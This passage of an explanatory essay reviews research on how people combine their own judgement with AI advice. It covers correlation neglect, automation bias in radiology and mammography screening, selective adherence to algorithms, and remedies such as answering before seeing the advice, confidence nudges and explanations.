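Signal detection theory provides a benchmark. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. An observer gets a noisy impression of each case. Impressions are stronger on average when there is a signal, such as a cancer, than when there is only noise, but the two ranges overlap. *d′* ("d-prime") measures how well the observer can tell signal from noise. It is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the impressions, and it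 is 0 when the observer can't tell them apart at all.

The measure *d′* separates the ability to tell cases apart from the willingness to say yes. A radiologist who starts recalling women on weaker evidence finds more cancers and raises more false alarms, but their *d′* stays the same.

Let *h* be the person's *d′* and *m* the machine's. If their errors are independent, the best possible *d′* for the team is √(*h*² + *m*²). With *h* = 1.5 and *m* = 2, that is √6.25, or 2.5. But a person and a machine that examine the same image tend to make some of the same errors. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the best the team can do is

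*d′*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2*rhm*) / (1 − *r*²)

The table applies this to the same person and machine. The last column assumes that half the cases contain a signal and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| | Best *d′* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Person alone** | 1.5 | 77% |
| **Machine alone** | 2 | 84% |
| **Team, independent errors** | 2.5 | 89% |
| **Team, *r* = 0.25** | 2.25 | 87% |
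| **Team, *r* = 0.5** | 2.08 | 85% |
| **Team, *r* = 0.75** | 2 | 84% |

When the person's and the machine's errors are independent, the person, who is the weaker partner, adds five percentage points to the team's accuracy. The gain falls to about one point when the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and to zero at 0.75, as if the person's judgment added no new evidence to the machine's.

The benchmark assumes that the person knows how strong both impressions are. In the earlier example with accuracies of 60% and 70%, the person and the aid exchanged only yes-or-no answers, so nobody could do better than by always following the aid.

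### Counting the same evidence twice

To reach the benchmark, the person has to give each impression the right weight. The machine's impression should get 1.33 times the weight of the person's own if their errors are independent, and 2.5 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because much of what the person noticed is then already in the machine's output. Someone who overlooks this shows correlation neglect, which means treating opinions that rest on shared information as independent evidence.

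In this example, correlation neglect hardly affects the team's ability to tell signal from noise, since *d′* falls only from 2.08 to 2.06. It distorts the person's confidence much more, because they believe the team has a *d′* of 2.5 and are too sure of every answer. This overconfidence leads to bad decisions when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is still below 7%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

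Now suppose that the AI also flags half of the healthy people the doctor flags, because the same harmless shadow misleads both. Among a million people, 490 who are ill still get both flags, but the number of healthy people who get both rises from about 100 to about 5,000. The chance of disease after two flags is then 9%, but a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will believe it is 83% and start treatment.

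Amin and colleagues built a general model of this mistake. A person and an AI each have some of the many small clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person gives the AI's estimate the weight its accuracy would deserve if all its clues were new. The expected squared error of the person's answer is then

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

*a* is the amount of information in the AI's estimate, measured as one divided by its error variance. *T* is *a* plus the person's own information and what everyone knew beforehand. The first part of the formula is the error the person would make if nothing overlapped, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

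The model has four regimes. In augmentation, the AI makes the person more accurate than they would be alone, and in impairment it makes them less accurate. In automation, the AI alone does better than the person, whether or not the person has its help. In complementarity, the person with the AI does better than either could alone. Augmentation is weaker than complementarity, because a person can improve with the AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone.

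The regime depends on the overlap and on how much information the AI has. These are the results if the person's own information is worth as much as what everyone knew beforehand:

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | Never | Until the AI has 2.6 times the person's information | Above 2.6 times |
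| **60%** | Until the AI has 0.4 times the person's information | From 0.4 to 1.2 times | Above 1.2 times |
| **80%** | Until the AI has as much information as the person | Never | Once the AI has more |

Even a weak AI helps if the person already has less than half of the information it provides. If the person already has more than half, a weak AI does harm, because the person mistakes the repeated information for new information. An AI's score when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to its value as an aid, since the score could improve just because the AI got better at detecting what every doctor already sees.

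Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform a person working with AI if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. The second condition is essential because, in the model, a person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it, and the team would remain at least as good as the AI however capable the AI became. The model does not include the cost of the person's time, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research.

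### Radiologists with a more accurate program

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists found much the same mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, August 2026 version) describes how the radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

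The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one random patient with a condition and one without, it would assign the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85% of the time. The best possible combination of AI and radiologist would have done so 88% of the time. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, *d′* rises from about 1.5 to 1.7, so the radiologists had some information to add, but not much.

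When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the distance between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their answers came no closer to the specialists' judgement. Access to the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's help made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and made those who were rightly confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Extra information would not harm someone who used it perfectly, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly with their own judgment.

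Agarwal and colleagues found that the answers best fitted a model in which radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treat the two as independent. The first mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI, but ignoring the overlap between the two sources can make its predictions harmful. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is probably harmless and puts the chance of disease at 15%. The AI reports 40% because of the same shadow. The radiologist treats this as new evidence and raises the estimate, despite having already considered the shadow.

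These radiologists relied on the AI too little overall, but it still led them into errors in particular cases, which complicates the usual advice about automation bias. If a hospital told them to trust the AI more, that would correct the weight they give it but not the double counting. Advice to be sceptical would make them underweight it further.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. That conclusion applies to people who combine evidence as these radiologists did. They had seen 50 sample cases with the AI's output before they began. A radiologist who used the same program for a year might learn which of its warnings only repeat what they have already noticed. The program was also based on a 2019 design, and what a current one detects could overlap more or less with what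 radiologists see.

### The average over many experiments

The radiology result is typical of research on AI advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

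The outcome depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
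|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the loss on hotel reviews may also be due to the benchmark. If half of the reviews were fake and the errors were independent, perfectly combining people's 55% accuracy with the AI's 73% would give an accuracy only a little over 73%. People had almost nothing to contribute on that task, so any mistake in using the AI counted as a loss.

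The comparison is also demanding. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, and the team then has to beat the higher score. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average therefore mostly reflects teams in which a person reviews a complete answer from the AI.

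Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers test the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain, but the result closely resembles the one they obtained by hand two years earlier.

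Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task tended to do better. This finding comes from an exploratory comparison of experiments that also differed in other ways, so it justifies testing the division of labour but does not prove that it works.

Most participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Teams did somewhat better in those conditions, scoring 0.12 standard deviations above the better partner, compared with 0.17 below in the other conditions. Neither figure clearly differs from zero, and no experiment compared people with and without this feedback. Still, a doctor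 who eventually sees biopsy results may combine evidence better than a volunteer who never learns the right answers.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, in which help from a language model raised diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations compared with physicians working without one. But *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model.

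In one exception, reported in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which was right 71% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B alone was right only 39% of the time, less often than the average person, but it still improved people's results by 16 percentage points. GPT-4o improved them by 24. The models therefore differed by 32 points when tested alone but by only 8 in how much they helped people. This supports the argument by Amin and colleagues that solo accuracy is a poor measure of an assistant. Both models are now old, and people have less to add to current ones.

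Berger and colleagues note that when a formula merges independent judgements from people and AI, the combination reliably outperforms both. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes one such result, in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than those of either alone. Since people's knowledge is useful in these combinations, much of the shortfall in the experiments must come from how people use advice. Organisations can change that by giving people and AI different work.

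### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial, which enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, did this on a large scale, comparing AI-supported screening with the usual two readings per mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, and standard screening found 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). These rates give a *d′* of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without.

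The program mainly determined how much human attention each mammogram received. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. If 12 mammograms in 100 are high-risk, they need 24 readings and the other 88 need one each, for a total of 112 instead of the usual 200. This is a 44% reduction, the same as in the trial.

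An error by the program does less harm under this arrangement than when a person accepts or rejects its diagnosis. If the program gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist still reads the image instead of two. Radiologists also reread fewer ordinary images, so they can spend more time on suspicious ones.

The design did not remove automation bias, however, because the program also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read. The only reader of a low-risk image could still be falsely reassured, as in the experiments on unmarked cancers. The trial shows that the gains outweighed any such losses, but it can't show how large the losses were or how much of the gain came from sorting the images.

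In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, while the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found this better than conventional reading. Because the AI can't influence the first two readings, errors should be less correlated, but radiologists still have to do both readings.

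The MASAI result is a clear case of augmentation. We can't tell whether it was also complementarity, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. The share that rose from 73.8% to 80.5% is the cancers found at screening out of those plus the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. This share can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

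In the trial, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group than in the other group. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is about one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found at screening, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. Some of the other six might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, women screened with AI were less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

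More evidence will come from a larger trial that England started at 30 sites in November 2026 (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### Following advice selectively

A team can also treat people unfairly even when the machine's advice is fair. Suppose a program recommends investigating 20 of every 100 benefit claimants in each of two ethnic groups, and its advice is equally accurate for both. If officials act on 90% of the recommendations about one group and 60% of those about the other, they investigate 18 of every 100 claimants in the first group and 12 of every 100 in the second. Auditors who check only the program find nothing wrong. If the groups are the same size, the officials follow 75% of the recommendations overall, which looks like healthy independent judgement.

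Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested it in the Netherlands with simulated decisions about teachers' contracts. Members of the public were more likely to follow negative advice when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The algorithm therefore did not create the prejudice, but its advice gave people a respectable reason to act on it.

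The 1,345 civil servants in the last of the three experiments did not show the pattern, although people often cite this research as evidence about officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had just become a national issue, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the bias depends on what officials have recently learned to watch for, and it could return as memory of the scandal fades.

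In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, with release without a cash payment as the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges who used risk scores in sentencing often declined to give young defendants the harsher sentences that their high scores implied.

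The Virginia overrides show why selective following isn't always a bias. Youth raises the score because it strongly predicts reoffending, but many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy. They were applying a value that the score left out. Such a legitimate reason is much harder to find for the pattern in Kentucky, although judges see facts about a case that researchers don't have.

People may also follow a machine selectively because of their expectations about machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while the others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers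 randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. It was a little smaller without most of those adjustments. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The experiment did not compare groups of students, but in practice such teachers would leave more students with marks that were too low.

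The reason for the effect is less clear than the effect itself. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent and responsible. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying that choice. Perhaps teachers expect a machine to be strict, so a harsh mark from one looks less like a mistake.

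Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were selective in a useful way, rejecting unfair advice and accepting fair advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. A single recommendation to reject an applicant looks the same from either system, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot notice that the discriminatory system's rejections fall mostly on one group.

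### Biases that outlast the machine

A machine's influence can continue after people stop using it. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers classify images in a simulated medical task. Some received advice from an AI that made the same systematic error on one kind of image. Those volunteers made that error more often than people without the AI, and they kept making it when they later did the task alone.

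The volunteers were not doctors and the disease was invented, so the experiment can't show how long such an effect would last in a clinic. But the effect matters to anyone who treats human review as a safeguard, because a hospital that withdrew a faulty program would still employ the people who had learned from it. If the hospital then judged the next program against their unaided decisions, it might approve one with the same fault.

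An inherited bias can also grow if developers train a new system on human decisions that an earlier system influenced. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot demonstrated the steps of this loop in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024). Participants briefly saw groups of faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, although it was the correct answer only half the time. An AI trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants chose "sad" about 50% of the time at first, and about 56% of the time after they saw the AI's answers.

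The increase from 53% to 65% can happen without any fault in the program. Suppose that 53 people in 100 call each of many ambiguous groups "sad". A program trained to match as many human answers as possible will call all of those groups "sad", because that is the more common answer. This turns a slight human tendency into a fixed rule. People then move part of the way towards that rule, so a system trained on their new answers starts from a stronger tendency than the first did.

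The loop requires training data made up of people's judgements. It weakens if developers can train the model on outcomes that don't depend on those judgements, such as biopsy results. For decisions such as hiring, they often can't, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Glickman and Sharot did not find the same growth in bias when people interacted only with other people, whose answers were noisier and less biased. They also found that an accurate AI made people's own judgements more accurate. People learn from both biased and accurate machines, and without feedback on their answers they can't easily tell which kind they are learning from.

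## What reduces the biases

A remedy for automation bias is useful only if it leads people to reject more of the machine's wrong advice without rejecting too much of its right advice. A hospital could end automation bias by switching off its mammography program, for example, but it would miss cancers that the program finds. Many experiments measure only how people handle wrong advice, so a remedy that simply makes people trust the machine less will appear to work.

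### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people think before they can accept advice. It targets anchoring and commission errors. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked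 the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI right (calculated from the other rows)** | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, though people without AI still did much better on the same meals. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered that share by about five percentage points. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

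If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would help only with an AI that is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong one time in 20, forcing would lead to nearly four fewer correct answers in every 100. These estimates are rough because the five-point loss comes from small differences between rounded averages.

Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the advice was wrong, the share of them who got the whole task right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Those who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the designs that best protect people from wrong advice.

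Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when it came with an explanation from a language model.

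### Heart sounds and a failing program

The most direct test of forcing as a safeguard is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In the study, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification first. The other half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it.

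The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. In the last block, the physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial is much better evidence that making physicians answer first didn't help than that it hurt, because with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about −2 to 27 points.

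The physicians who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's gave first answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Their mistake was to then replace correct answers with the AI's incorrect ones. Their confidence in their first answers dropped before their trust in the AI did, so they seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements as a sign that they were getting worse.

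Switching to the AI's answer was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the doctor should expect the AI to be right in about eight of every nine disagreements, and so should nearly always switch. Forcing people to answer first gives them an independent answer to compare with the machine's, but they still need a way to know which is better.

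Only six of the 48 said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and eighteen said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Yet the decline was clear from the first answers, because the same doctor would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten. One doctor may not notice this during a shift, but a hospital that stored first answers from many doctors could detect it within a day. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to spot malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. They add that answering first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, which a single session can't measure.

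### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

A system can flag the cases that need more thought instead of making people think harder about every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

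Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour depended on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

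Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which used a similar design and an older model, planted errors lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points. The nudge may therefore recover about half of that loss, although the interval is also consistent with much less or nearly all of it.

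Because the trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, it can't show which of them worked. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could only make physicians more cautious in general. A good remedy needs to show them where to be cautious, and the light could also do that.

The score covers all six cases, so any harm from rejecting good advice was smaller than the benefit from rejecting bad advice. In ordinary use, though, far fewer than half of the recommendations should contain serious errors. If the nudge raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 4.8 on the sound ones, the average gain would be the observed 7.6 points. With only one flawed recommendation in ten, the same nudge would lower the average score by 2.3 points. Separate results for the flawed and sound cases would show how large each effect was.

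The light also has to work for errors the researchers did not plant. A second model can probably spot a planted flaw more easily than a mistake it would have made itself, and one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was from the same family as the adviser. If all three raters share the adviser's mistake, the light will look reassuring, and a physician who takes it as independent confirmation will be more confident in a wrong diagnosis than without the light.

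### Training, crews and accountability

Organisations often respond to automation bias by warning people about it. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested training that explained the bias and the errors it leads to. Trained participants made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors.

Trained people can check a wrong instruction when the machine gives one, but nothing prompts them to check when it misses an event. To catch missed events, they would have to keep checking all the time, and a lecture doesn't make that effort easier to sustain. Training therefore needs to be combined with a change in the task, such as a scheduled scan of the instruments.

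People may learn more from experiencing an aid's failure than from being warned about it, as they did in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues. Trainers could stage such failures, but they would have to be realistic in frequency as well as kind, because someone who sees a good aid fail three times in an hour may start ignoring it.

Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did. If one person misses 41% of unannounced events, as in the 1999 cockpit experiment, two people checking independently would both miss only about 17%. If a crew does no better than one person, its members must be missing nearly all the same events. Both rely on the same aid, and each may assume that the other is watching the gauges.

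Accountability is another possible remedy. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, holding airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had held them accountable. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes more checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

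Students were easier to influence than airline pilots. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's instruction may add little, whereas students in a simulator start with no such responsibility. What people are accountable for also matters. A hospital that judges radiologists by how many images they read per hour gives them a reason to check less.

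Payment had a similar effect in the "I don't know" experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, where people who could lose money consulted a misleading AI less often. Such incentives only help people who have some means of checking and could have found the right answer with more effort.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation of why the machine reached its answer can help users notice bad reasoning, but only if they read it, understand it and compare it with the case. They may find it quicker to accept the answer, so explanations may not solve the problem as many designers expected.

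*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives an example in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Studying the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so participants accepted the AI's answer. A program's route through a maze is easier to check because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall, but a reader has to know the market to judge a program's three paragraphs on why a business idea will fail.

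An explanation can be persuasive even when it is hard to check. In a field experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes 72 of the evaluators as experts and the other 156 as community screeners. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

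*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that evaluators given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, made better decisions than those without AI. The reasons made people follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions further. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a later version of the study, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Evaluators who read the reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel wanted to advance.

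The two versions differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice, but neither found that the explanations added anything to a bare recommendation. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard. Nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed, so an evaluator who rejected an entry the panel liked may have been right.

The effect of an explanation may depend on who reads it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a study of skin-disease diagnosis. AI help made laypeople more accurate, mostly because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead primary care clinicians, who did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation.

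Seeing a model's reasoning helped radiologists find its errors and make better decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of written cases with images. Some saw only GPT-4's diagnosis, some saw its five most likely diagnoses, and some saw its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning may have been easier to check than to produce, because a radiologist can compare a statement such as "there is fluid at the base of the left lung" with the image in a few seconds.

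A loan experiment suggests that the content of an explanation matters too. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes showing some loan evaluators the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. They didn't disagree with it much more often than other evaluators, but they chose better when to override it. A remedy should have this effect, because they rejected more wrong advice without trusting the algorithm less overall. A list of factors gives evaluators something to check, such as whether two factors contradict each other, without arguing for the conclusion.

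Explanations can also address a machine's unfairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with biased parole recommendations and explanations about their fairness, and found that the explanations reduced the bias in people's decisions. The researchers simulated both the AI and the explanations, so they knew the exact size and direction of the bias. A real developer who knew that much would usually do better to correct the recommendations. The explanations would be more useful where a developer knows of a bias but can't yet remove it.

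Early results in this field can change. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) traces the history of a paper by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, first titled "The Persuasion Paradox". People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right. In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision with a new title. It reports that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and it concludes that no single kind works for every task. A gap that large may well be real, but one experiment with this result doesn't justify replacing explanations with probabilities everywhere.

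### Advice in other forms

A system can also show people more of the evidence and give them less of a conclusion. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder split 27 pilots handling simulated aircraft icing into three groups of nine. One group had a display that showed the aircraft's condition, another had one that showed what to do, and the third had neither. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without one, especially if the display gave commands.

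Pilots who are told only that there is ice on the tail still have to work out a response, and while doing so they may notice that the aircraft isn't handling as it would with ice there. A system that tells them what to do lets them skip that step. This may be worth the risk when they have only seconds to act and the system is very reliable.

Systems that do long analyses can break the work into pieces. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which an AI laid out its subgoals and assumptions for users to edit, which helped them check and steer the results. This is one of the few tested remedies for adopting a designer's assumptions. It would have suited the analysts in the farming cooperative trial, who needed to see that "productivity means yield per hectare" was a choice before it was written into the code. But it helps only with assumptions the system can list, so those that nobody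 thought of stay hidden.

Another idea is to have the machine argue both sides. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the MIT Solve researchers propose testing reasons to accept an entry alongside reasons to reject it. This should weaken anchoring if people anchor because a first answer brings to mind only the evidence that fits it. But it might make strong and weak cases look evenly matched, since a language model can write a fluent argument for almost anything. A trial should therefore check whether people reject good advice more often.

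People also differ in what help they need. Harvard SEAS describes a proposal for decision support that uses reinforcement learning to choose what to show each person in each situation. The researchers found that this improved accuracy. An adaptive system could use forcing only in the cases where it helps, if it can identify them.

### Preventing inherited bias

None of these remedies was designed for people who have already picked up a machine's mistakes. In experiments by Vicente and Matute, volunteers kept making an AI's error after they stopped using the AI. Warnings seem unlikely to help, since they did not stop biased autocomplete suggestions from shifting people's opinions.

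Feedback is a better candidate, because people learned the error from examples and might unlearn it the same way. A radiologist who sees biopsy results for cases the program cleared will find out what it misses. The results have to come from outside the program and cover a sample of the cases it cleared as well as those it flagged. Otherwise the feedback will miss the same errors as the program. Answering before the machine does might also help, since people who practise their own judgement have something to compare with the machine's pattern. Testing this would require an experiment that follows people after the machine is removed.

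### The European duty to oversee

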